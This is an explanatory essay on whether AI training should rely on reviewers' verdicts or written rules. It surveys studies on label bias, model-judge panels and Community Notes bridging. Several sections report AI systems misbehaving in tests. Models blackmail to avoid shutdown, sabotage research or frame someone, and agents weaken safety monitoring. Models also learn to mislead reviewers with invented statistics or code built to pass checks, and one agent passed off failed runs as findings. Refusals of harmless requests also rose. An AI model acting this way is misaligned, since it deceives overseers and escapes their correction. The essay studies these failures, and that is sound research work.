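A reviewer who read the code would catch crude tricks, but the model could still learn to please the reviewer. OpenAI describes a problem called reward-seeking, in which a model acts on its idea of what its grader rewards instead of on what its designers intended. Partly trained versions of several leading models have reasoned explicitly about what the grader wants. Such a model might behave well only where it expects a careful reviewer, in which case its good record under review would reveal little about how it acts elsewhere.

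### Learning the reasons

The closest experiment on unforeseen cases also comes from Anthropic. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model that handles email learns that it is about to be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair, so it could blackmail them. In two others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved after different kinds of extra training, averaged across these three dilemmas.

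| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, keeping only responses without misconduct | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that discuss the ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

In every training example about similar dilemmas, the model behaved properly. A label recording whether it broke the rule would therefore be the same in the second and third rows, but the results were very different. To get the better responses, the researchers told the model to be honest about its uncertainty, follow established norms and leave final decisions to people, then removed these instructions before training. In one such response, the model notes that changing performance data would falsify records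 and decides to raise its objections through proper channels. In a response written without the instructions, the model also avoids the misconduct but explains less about why.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried selecting examples with the reward model that Anthropic used for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Selecting by predicted endorsement in this way worked even worse than simply removing the misconduct, and this is the closest the study comes to a direct comparison of the two labels. The researchers think the reward model was poor at judging what behaviour was appropriate in these situations. An endorsement label is little help if the reviewer, or the model used in the reviewer's place, can't judge the case well.

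In the advice data, by contrast, the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to discuss it. A model drafted each answer, then rewrote it with the relevant part of Claude's constitution in view. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%. Nearly all the benefit therefore depended on carefully reviewing each answer against a written principle. But the review also changed the answer, so the model was trained on a corrected response and not just on a verdict on the original.

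Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did best in these audits. Kutasov and colleagues therefore consider training on cases like the test risky, because it can improve the test result without reducing misbehaviour much elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

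Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs also helped. Together they cut an experimental model's blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail and many described ordinary difficult conversations. The researchers included narration in the stories to show how a character reaches a decision. The advantage lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmless behaviour.

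Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why these methods work, and don't expect the methods to prevent reward hacking if the training tasks encourage it. They also found that models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what "you" think. The models had apparently learned the principles partly as facts about a character called Claude.

### When principles don't carry over

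A later assessment from Anthropic is less optimistic. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement about Anthropic's training rather than the result of one experiment, but it covers more than the three dilemmas.

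OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a clear failure. Midtraining means training a model on extra documents after its initial training and before it learns to carry out tasks. The researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the right action, and a second copy on the same number of documents about AIs that choose the wrong one. A third copy received no midtraining on either set. All three then learned mathematical reasoning and coding.

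On multiple-choice questions similar to the training documents, the three models ranked in the expected order. On more realistic conversations, the first two mostly scored about the same. When the models acted as agents, all three had indistinguishable average scores. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on documents about misbehaving AIs did better than the one trained on documents about well-behaved ones.

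These documents also explained why the AI had rejected the alternative, so including reasons isn't always enough. OpenAI left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, whereas Anthropic's experiments included some. Anthropic's documents also described one particular constitution. Either difference might explain the conflicting results.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tests how easily later training can undo this kind of lesson. In its invented world, an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter that shares out the work or by choosing the cheapest crew. The researchers trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which both approaches led to the same choice. When the two approaches later conflicted, the model followed the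 charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew reduced this to 13%.

Those 164 examples were only 2% of the total, but they were the only ones that showed which approach to follow. Breach and endorsement labels also agree in most cases. A model could train on thousands of visitors in dirty boots and clean bare feet without any evidence of which kind of label it was learning. A few visitors in new shoes might provide that evidence, so a developer who wants a model to learn the purpose of a rule should label cases like those most carefully.

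In another experiment, all the examples followed the charter but illustrated only five of its seven clauses. A model that had read documents about the charter followed the other two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that hadn't. For a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The improvement shrank when the researchers also removed worked examples of the two clauses from the documents, leaving only descriptions.

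This charter is a list of literal rules, which may be why it carried over so poorly. For example, if two crews are otherwise tied, the one with the lower registry rank gets the voyage, and a general sense of fairness wouldn't lead anyone to that rule. A document about broader principles might do better. The researchers also ran most of their setups only once and used publicly known methods, which may be worse than the leading companies' methods.

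Methods developed by aiming directly at a test can sometimes work beyond it, too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods against ten problems, such as deception and sycophancy, by repeatedly trying to raise scores on public tests. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't used, in longer audits and on larger models. The agents had to raise scores on several tests at once, which may have kept them from settling on a method that worked for only one.

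### Behaviour under pressure

In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) tested whether a constitution helps a model resist attacks it has never seen. They first trained on failed and successful jailbreaks, but this generalised poorly to new ones. They then had Claude Opus 5 write roughly 18,000 advice conversations and stories based on Claude's constitution, none containing a jailbreak or a harmful request. As a control, Opus 5 wrote a similar collection based on a handbook about careful work, with no ethical content.

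The researchers used each collection to train a small adjustment to another model's weights, and then subtracted one adjustment from the other:

W′ = W + α(Δ₁ − Δ₂).

W stands for the original weights, Δ₁ for the adjustment learned from the constitution, Δ₂ for the one learned from the control, and α for the strength of the combined adjustment. Subtracting one adjustment from the other removes much of what the two collections share, such as their style.

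On attacks that build up over several messages, the constitution adjustment alone raised a 4-billion-parameter model's defence success rate by about 15 percentage points, and the subtracted version raised it by about 30. The control adjustment weakened the model's defence against single-message attacks, so thoughtful-sounding text without the ethical content was not enough.

Written instructions worked about as well as these adjustments against short attacks, but their effect faded when the researchers inserted long passages from books between the instructions and the attack. With enough text in between, a model with instructions did worse than one without them. A developer who relies on a written policy in the prompt therefore needs to test it in long conversations.

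The adjusted model refused more harmless requests (up 10 to 18 percentage points) and got worse at coding and using tools. Part of its resistance may be caution. But against the multi-message attacks, one version still beat a method that directly makes a model refuse more, at every strength tested. Effects were generally smaller and less consistent in three other model families. Baines and colleagues also cite Cho and colleagues (2026), who found that constitutional documents helped in several settings, but less when a model had to resist active pressure.

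Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, come closer to testing endorsement labels. These OpenAI researchers used realistic conversations to reward a model for traits that are hard to reduce to literal conditions, such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. The model did better on 44 of 53 other tests than a model given the same amount of reinforcement learning without these conversations.

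The improvement also carried over to other subjects. Training only on health conversations reduced deception and reward hacking elsewhere, and training without any health or science conversations still improved answers about health. When the researchers told both models to adopt harmful personas, the trained model's performance fell less than the other model's. The trained model remained just as responsive to prompts that asked for better health advice, so it had not become resistant to prompts in general.

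It also held up better after further training on bad medical advice, especially on tests unrelated to health. But the other model in that comparison had received no reinforcement learning, so the benefit may come from reinforcement learning in general and not from the traits. The researchers also didn't train a third model on literal rules covering the same conversations, which they would need to compare the two labels.

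### When instructions run out or change

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Kundu and colleagues found that large chatbots could learn to be generally harmless from a single broad principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", though more detailed principles still gave better control over specific harms. In 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which trains a model to interpret written safety rules by reasoning about their text before it answers.

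In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it argues that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The guidance now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI dropped much of its detailed advice on style and is exploring ways to teach models why the principles matter.

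Instructions still matter when a model uses judgement, because the scheme is based on being faithful to what people want, and an instruction is usually the clearest evidence of that. OpenAI also sets limits that the model may not cross. This resembles Hart's view of judging. A model can still misjudge how much freedom it has. In October 2026, OpenAI described agents that had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

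Rewriting a document like the Model Spec doesn't by itself change a model that has already learned from an older version. The voyage experiment suggests that a small number of new examples can change how a model behaves without changing how it describes its behaviour. After training on the 164 examples, the model mostly chose the cheapest crew, but in conversation it recited and endorsed the charter about as readily as before. If a developer changes a rule by adding new verdicts, the model may keep describing the old rule to users.

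### What reliance on judgement costs

A reviewer's judgement can be better than the written rule, but like a legal standard, it gives the people being judged less notice of what is allowed. A forum user can check a draft against a list of banned features, but if the forum's filter imitates a reviewer, the user has to guess both what the reviewer would think and how well the filter has learned that reviewer's views.

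Training on reviewers' judgement also makes audits harder. An auditor can check a breach label one condition at a time and recompute the result. To check an endorsement label, the auditor needs new reviewers, who may disagree with the original ones for legitimate reasons. Questioning the model about its principles is a poor substitute, as the charter model's answers show. Baines and colleagues compare the charter model with one that Anthropic researchers had trained to seek reward, which took destructive actions but looked normal in conversational tests.

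Mistakes also take longer to correct when labellers record only overall verdicts. Suppose a forum has been removing posts that name a private company, and decides to allow them. If labellers recorded separately whether each post named a private company, the forum can delete that condition and recompute every label. If it has only overall verdicts, it may not know which removals depended on the company's name. Having three reviewers spend two minutes each on 5,000 affected posts would take 500 hours, and the forum would then have to retrain its filter. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the forum would only have to edit the policy and check that the model applied the new wording as intended.

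## Do models learn their reviewers' biases?

If most labellers share a prejudice, the model learns it as part of the task. A forum can't delete that prejudice from 5,000 overall verdicts the way it can delete a bad condition from its written policy, because no labeller writes it down. If reviewers differ, the model can learn who is judging and adapt to that person's habits. If reviewers tend to approve certain wrong answers, training can teach the model to produce more answers like them.

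### A prejudice that labellers share

The early evidence comes from research on toxic language. *Annotators with Attitudes*, a 2021 paper, reports two online studies in which people of varied backgrounds and politics rated the toxicity of posts that contained anti-Black language, were written in African American English, or were vulgar. Raters who were more conservative, or who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic but more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A developer couldn't correct both errors by moving the threshold, because raising it would clear some harmless dialect posts but also let through more racist ones.

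These are associations, so they don't prove that the beliefs caused the ratings. But they do mean that a label depends on who is in the pool of labellers. Suppose one group calls a post toxic 70% of the time and another group 30%. If three-quarters of the labellers come from the first group, the average label is 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3, or 0.60, and a majority vote labels the post toxic. If a quarter do, the average is 0.40 and the vote labels it acceptable. Hiring ten times as many people from the same pool would only give a more precise estimate of the same average.

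Language models now do much of this labelling, and they can add their own errors. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared seven language models with human raters on news comments. The main comparison used 1.25 million comments and counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic, which was true of 7.6%. The models tended to wrongly treat the word "you" as a sign of toxicity. Claude Haiku 5.5, an Anthropic model, called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

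| Comments that most raters considered non-toxic | Share that Haiku flagged | Share that a single human rater flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No "you" | 12% | 6% |
| Four or more uses of "you" | 51% | 10% |

People showed a slight tendency in the same direction, so Haiku's tendency may be an exaggerated form of a human one. But the comparison doesn't show where Haiku's tendency came from.

The error matters because "you" is more common deeper in a thread. Among non-toxic comments, 23% of those that start a thread address somebody directly, compared with 61% of those six or more replies down. The share of toxic comments rises by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply according to Haiku's labels, but falls by 0.12 points according to people's labels. A researcher who relied on Haiku would conclude that online arguments escalate, which the human labels don't show. Rewriting "you" in the third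 person removed two-thirds of the false rise. Showing Haiku the comment that each reply was answering made the problem worse, although similar added context had helped Anthropic's exchange classifier.

Yue and Vance also prove when a labeller's errors can create a pattern that isn't there. Let Zᵢ be 1 if people consider comment i toxic and Yᵢ be 1 if the model flags it. Let t be the share of toxic comments that the model flags, and f the share of non-toxic ones. A trend, such as the slope of toxicity on reply depth, is a weighted sum of labels whose weights wᵢ add up to zero. The trend in the model's labels is then

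Σ wᵢYᵢ = (t − f) Σ wᵢZᵢ + Σ wᵢeᵢ,

where eᵢ is Yᵢ − t for a toxic comment and Yᵢ − f for a non-toxic one. If the errors have nothing to do with depth, the last sum is close to zero and the trend only shrinks. With t at 70% and f at 10%, for example, 60% of it remains. If false alarms become more common with depth, the last sum can produce a trend from nothing. Training probably works in a similar way. Random errors in the labels mostly weaken what a model learns, while errors that follow a pattern teach it the pattern.

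Checking how well labels agree with people's, as is usual, would miss this. When the researchers made Haiku and Google's Gemma flag as many comments as people did, Haiku agreed with people better (a kappa of 0.31, against 0.26 for Gemma). Yet Haiku's labels still showed toxicity rising with depth, while Gemma's showed a fall close to that in the human labels. Even labels with a kappa of 0.9 could show anything from a clear fall to a clear rise. A developer who chooses a labeller by its agreement with people may therefore choose the more biased one.

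Haiku also flagged "you" too often on Reddit, on the social network Gab and on Wikipedia's discussion pages, but not in conversations between people and chatbots. The fault may therefore harm chatbot training data less than it harms content filters. The human labels are also limited because most comments had only four raters, who couldn't see the comment being replied to.

Another human fault also appears in models. People often use background statistics in their own guesses but think less of someone else who does so, for instance by guessing that a man is more likely than a woman to be the surgeon because most surgeons are men. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (Banaji, 2026) reports that in over 5,000 trials, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both older models, condemned a hypothetical person for the same reasoning they had used themselves, and did so more than people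 do. The models could have learned this from ordinary text during their initial training, so it isn't evidence that reviewers' verdicts taught it to them. But a developer who uses such a model as a reviewer will get verdicts that reflect that double standard.

### Learning who is judging

Reviewers who share no common prejudice can still have their own consistent habits. Suppose one judge grants shared custody in 30% of cases of a certain kind and a colleague grants it in 5%. If they hear equal numbers of these cases, a model that doesn't know who is judging will predict a 17.5% chance, which matches neither judge's rate. A model that can identify the judge will give very different forecasts for two families with the same facts but different judges. Both forecasts may be accurate and useful to a lawyer, but using the judge's identity would be a fault in a model that decides cases, because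 the outcome would depend on whose habits the model was copying.

In *The Judge Variable*, Zambrano (2025) looked for such habits in 18,937 French appeal rulings on where children should live after their parents separate. A language model extracted the facts from each decision, and standard statistical models used them to predict whether the child would live with the mother, the father or both. Some of these models each learned from a single judge's rulings, while a general model learned from many judges' rulings as if the judges were interchangeable.

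The single-judge models consistently did better than the general model, even though the general model had 20 to 100 times as much data. The best had an F1 score of 92.85%, compared with 82.63% for the general model. If judges only applied the law to the facts, the general model should have done at least as well. The single-judge models also failed to transfer to cases that other judges had decided, so they had apparently learned something particular to each judge.

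The gap of ten points overstates the typical advantage, because it compares the best of the single-judge models with the one general model. About two-thirds of all the rulings placed the child with the mother, and a judge who did so nearly every time would be easy to predict for that reason alone. The cases may also differ by region. Courts ordered shared living arrangements in 5% of the rulings from Montpellier and 20% of those from Pau, so a single-judge model could learn what local families are like rather than what the judge prefers. Finally, the facts came from the judgment itself, so a model could learn how a judge describes a case after deciding in the father's favor.

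Giving real judges identical files would have ruled out most of these explanations, but Zambrano considered it impractical. Spamann and Klöhn did this with 31 judges in the war crimes experiment, where a defendant's remorse appeared to affect the verdicts, though they had far fewer decisions to analyze.

A judge can have a stable habit without being prejudiced. French law allows one judge to give more weight to the child's wishes and another to keeping the existing arrangement. The rulings show that judges differ, but not which of them, if any, is wrong.

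A model can learn such habits even when the reviewer's name is hidden. Zambrano replaced the judges' names with pseudonyms to comply with French privacy law, but the models could still learn each judge's pattern because the rulings remained grouped by judge. If the data aren't grouped by reviewer, a model may still identify the reviewer from the town, the writing style or a few earlier choices. In *TASTE*, models given examples of experts' choices often used them to infer which techniques particular researchers liked.

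### Learning what persuades the reviewer

Both of those biases exist in the labels before training starts. A model can also find weaknesses in its reviewers that no earlier label had revealed, because it tries many answers and training reinforces whichever ones win approval. Let c be the share of answers that are right, a the share of right answers that reviewers approve, and b the share of wrong answers that they approve. The overall approval rate is

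c × a + (1 − c) × b.

Suppose a model is right half the time, and reviewers approve 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is 60%. If it learns to defend its wrong answers so well that reviewers approve 65% of them, the rate rises to 72.5%. To get the same rise by answering correctly more often, it would have to raise its accuracy from 50% to about 81%. On a hard task, learning to argue better may be much easier than improving accuracy that much.

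Flattery can win approval, and a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues found that a model trained to be helpful became more likely to flatter its users. The model could also mislead people about the facts, but in that part of the study the researchers had explicitly told it to deceive. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether ordinary training would make a model mislead people when nobody had asked it to.

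The researchers used two tasks. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. They trained the question-answering model with a reward model that imitated people's ratings. One version of the reward model learned from people who had judged arguments about such passages with no time limit, and another from visitors to a website who compare chatbots' answers. For the programming task, the researchers had noticed that people checked code with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

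They then recruited 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to judge the answers in three minutes each, and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs in ten. The reviewers earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether the work came from before or after the training.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after | Wrong work that reviewers accepted, before and after |
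|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. In the first row, reviewers ended up doing worse than chance. They hadn't become lazier, since they used the full three minutes per question both before and after, and spent slightly longer on the later programs.

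The trained model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and its arguments for wrong answers no longer contradicted themselves. Its faulty programs were harder to read, so reviewers relied on their own small tests, which the programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test its reviewer wrote but only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program.

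A control experiment points to the reward as the cause. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often when they were wrong. They also tried to catch the misleading answers with a detector that reads a model's internal activity. The detector was almost perfect on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but little better than guessing on these answers.

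These models were small by current standards and the reviewers had only minutes, but later work suggests that neither limit fully explains the problem. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each answer and still became more confident in GPT-4's mistakes. In Mahmoud and colleagues' 2026 experiments, where the reviewer was a model, the weak grader gave more and more false credit as training went on.

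### When the reviewer is a model

A model reviewer can have the same blind spots as the model whose work it judges. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested AI models on its own tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, using the grading standards it applies to its staff. The two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. In one task, GPT-6 Astra was testing models and set a limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. A reviewer with the same blind spot would have given it credit for the finding.

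A November follow-up covered six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the staff standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. A high score on general tests therefore doesn't guarantee work that a careful reviewer would accept.

Model reviewers may also prefer their own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that greater capability doesn't reduce this preference and can increase it.

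The formula for reward models shows how a reviewer model's preference for its own style would affect training. Let r₁ be the quality of an answer in that style, r₂ the quality of a human answer, and s the bonus the reviewer gives to the familiar style. The reviewer prefers the first answer with probability σ(r₁ − r₂ + s), where σ is the logistic function. With a bonus of one point, it picks the familiar answer 73% of the time when the two are equally good, and the human answer has to be one point better to be picked half the time. A model trained on these judgments can get the bonus by writing more like its reviewer, without improving its work.

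The preference can carry over if developers then use the new model to label data for the next one. If the final test also relies on a similar model, nobody will notice the preference.

### Do factual labels avoid the problem?

Recording only facts and letting a formula decide can produce harsher verdicts than trusting reviewers to judge, as the pet and meal codes showed. It also moves the judgement to an earlier stage, because somebody has to choose which facts count. The clothing code in the same study penalised short skirts, so it would penalise mainly women even if labellers measured every skirt perfectly.

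Crime prediction is the standard example. Courts may want to know whether a defendant will reoffend, but many crimes never come to light, so developers often use rearrest instead. Suppose 1,000 people return to each of two neighbourhoods after prison, and 400 in each commit another crime. Police patrol the first neighbourhood heavily and catch half of the reoffenders there, but only a quarter in the second. The records then contain 200 rearrests in the first and 100 in the second. These labels record arrests accurately, but a model trained on them will rate people from the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, even though both groups reoffended at the same rate. If police respond to the model's scores by sending more patrols there, the gap in the next set of records will be even larger.

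Other facts are much safer. Courts note whether a defendant turns up for a hearing, and that record doesn't depend on how many police patrol the defendant's street.

Literal conditions limit bias best when someone can check them directly and they cover everything that matters. In Wen and colleagues' control experiment for programs, rewarding the model for passing the two easiest tests taught it to write programs that fooled people, while rewarding it for passing the full set (34 tests on average) made it better at programming. Both rewards used literal conditions, but the full set covered much more. A developer with a test that thorough has little reason to rely on a hurried reviewer instead.

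Written rules can also reduce the differences between reviewers. Zambrano chose French custody cases because French law gives judges so little direction. It lists considerations such as the child's wishes and violence between the parents, but doesn't say how to weigh them. In Minnesota, judges must make detailed findings on each of twelve factors and explain how these led to the decision. A judge there would find it harder to act on an unexplained preference for mothers, though Zambrano's data don't show whether Minnesota's rulings are more consistent. Minnesota also forbids judges to let any single factor settle the case, so they still have to weigh the factors themselves.

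Detailed guidelines can do the same for labelling projects, as Röttger and colleagues' hate speech experiment showed, but only if labellers apply them. Haiku had the same written definitions of toxicity as the human raters but still flagged the friendly recommendation of an article.

Prejudice in a rule is easier to see than prejudice in a reviewer. A student can read a ban on short skirts, point out whom it affects and ask the school to change it. To show that a reviewer is harder on girls, she would need the reviewer's verdicts on many comparable students.

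## Can the reviewer be made fairer and more consistent?

Taking a majority vote among several reviewers reduces the effect of their independent errors but can amplify a bias they share. For example, a school that doubts one teacher's judgement of outfits can ask seven teachers and follow the majority. If each teacher independently misjudges 20% of outfits, the majority misjudges only about 3%, because at least four teachers would have to make the same mistake. But if the teachers share a prejudice against one style of dress, and each independently misjudges it 60% of the time, the majority misjudges it about 71% of the time.

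The overall error rate can hide this. If the disliked style makes up a tenth of all outfits, the panel errs 10% of the time, compared with 24% for a single teacher, but that style accounts for 70% of the panel's mistakes and only a quarter of the single teacher's.

### How much a panel of models adds

Developers often use several language models as a panel, hoping that models from different companies will make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct.

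The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel is worth about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, when independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. The best single model scored 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

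*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly reports that ten models provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges would. Changing the model family or the prompt style did not remove the errors the models shared. A developer who treats a unanimous panel of ten as ten independent confirmations will therefore be far too confident in the label.

### Getting reviewers to read a rule the same way

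Some disagreement among reviewers comes from the rule itself. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues turned principles from Anthropic's constitution into 56 rules, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity." Five models then judged whether chatbot answers in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations.

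The researchers measured disagreement with entropy. If a share p of the judges say that an answer complies, the entropy is

D = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

It is 0 when all five agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two.

Courts reduce this kind of disagreement with canons of interpretation, which are conventions for reading legal texts. He et al. adapted twelve of them as instructions for the models, including one to follow the ordinary meaning of the words and another to follow the rule's purpose. The table shows the average entropy over 5,000 conversations for the five rules that had divided the models most.

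| The answer must | No instruction | Follow the text | Follow the purpose | Best of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Want only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 |

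Telling the models to follow a rule's text worked about as well on average as telling them to follow its purpose, but neither worked best for every rule. For the rule about human control, telling them to follow the purpose slightly increased disagreement, perhaps because they had different ideas of what the rule was for.

He and colleagues also had a model rewrite five other rules to reduce disagreement, this time among twelve copies of one model that each followed a different canon. Changing "minimize overall threats to humanity" to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" cut the entropy from 0.413 to 0.033. The other four rules improved by similar amounts on conversations the rewriting model had not seen.

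However, judgments can agree without being correct, since a rule that no answer could break would produce perfect agreement. One rule originally required answers to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, but the new version only forbids promoting or condoning them. A neutral account of the Roman slave trade might break the original rule but not the new one. Most of the seven people who checked the final versions saw no substantial change in meaning, but they rejected four of the five rewrites from the simpler of two methods. He and colleagues acknowledge that greater consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule still does what its makers intended.

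### Requiring agreement across a divide

The social network X uses a method called bridging to deal with shared bias. In its Community Notes programme, volunteers write notes that correct misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful.

As Li, De and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, the core of the system predicts the rating that user u will give note n:

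r = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes helpful, and iᵤ is the user's own generosity. The numbers fᵤ and fₙ place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints that the system works out from past ratings. Their product is positive when the user and the note are on the same side. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness score, which measures its appeal regardless of viewpoint.

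Suppose μ is 0.5, all users are equally generous, and they fall into two camps at +1 and −1. The first camp all rate a note helpful and the second all rate it unhelpful. Setting fₙ to 0.5 explains every rating, so iₙ is 0, even if 90% of the raters come from the first camp. Another note gets an average rating of 0.9 from both camps, so its iₙ is 0.4. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri's *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) puts the threshold for showing a note at 0.4, so this note just qualifies. Both notes would have appeared under the majority rule that X used until February 2022, which required 84% approval.

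Bertani and colleagues compared the eight months before the change with the seven months after it. Contributors' ratings became less sharply divided into two camps, including among people active in both periods. X had told raters about the new rule, so they may have adjusted their behaviour. But contributors also rated one another's notes more negatively, and other changes at X could partly explain both trends.

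The bridging rule also left more notes without a decision. Ten independent people scored 160 notes, half from each period, and the later notes averaged 28.8, against 15.5 for the earlier ones. That difference could have been chance, so the evidence that the rule improved the notes is weaker than the evidence that it made ratings less partisan.

### Training writers to satisfy the raters

Li and colleagues proposed using these ratings to train language models to write notes, while people would still decide which notes to show. A reward model would predict how raters with various viewpoints would respond to a draft. The developers would then calculate the draft's expected iₙ and use it as the reward. This reward is an endorsement label with a divided public as the reviewer, so a draft that pleases only one side would get little reward.

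The proposal also identifies two ways this could go wrong. A model might learn to write notes that persuade both sides without being accurate, which Li and colleagues call "helpfulness hacking". It might also settle on a bland style that offends nobody, so they suggest also rewarding drafts that take a new approach.

X began admitting AI writers to Community Notes in September 2025. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of notes shown each day had grown by 86.0% a year later. That figure includes notes written by people, and other changes at X during the year could also have affected it, so it doesn't show how much the AI writers contributed.

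Most of the AI notes come from the Community Writer, a system built by X's own team. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those shown, while using only 22% of all ratings. One of its writing models learned from data on what raters had found helpful. Another model discards drafts that raters are unlikely to approve, and the system deletes proposed notes that are doing badly, sometimes after only three ratings. People still decide which notes appear, but models now do much of the selection beforehand.

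Miller and colleagues measure success by approval, so their results don't show whether the notes are accurate. They cite an earlier study in which 97% of notes about Covid-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but that study predates the AI writers. Wen and colleagues found that training on people's approval could raise approval without improving accuracy. But their reviewers had only minutes, while a false note on X has to get past raters from both sides, any of whom can check its sources.

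X has also tried having people and AI write notes together, with the model revising its draft in response to raters' comments. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed 19,146 versions of these notes. The model often adopted factual corrections and added context, but rarely subjective judgements about policy. The notes generally improved with revision, but X showed them less often than notes written by people or AI alone, partly because too few people rated them.

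### What a bridging reviewer leaves out

A rule that requires agreement tends to favour subjects people already agree on. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) analysed 2.3 million notes and found large differences between topics.

| Topic | Notes that X showed |
|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 27.2% |
| Cryptocurrency | 22.2% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 12.6% |
| Covid-19 and vaccines | 9.0% |
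| Elections | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 6.3% |

Differences in quality probably don't explain the whole difference, though notes on divisive subjects might be worse. *Community Notes* (2025), a paper about participation in different languages, cites a report on election misinformation by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, in which 74% of accurate notes never got enough agreement for X to show them.

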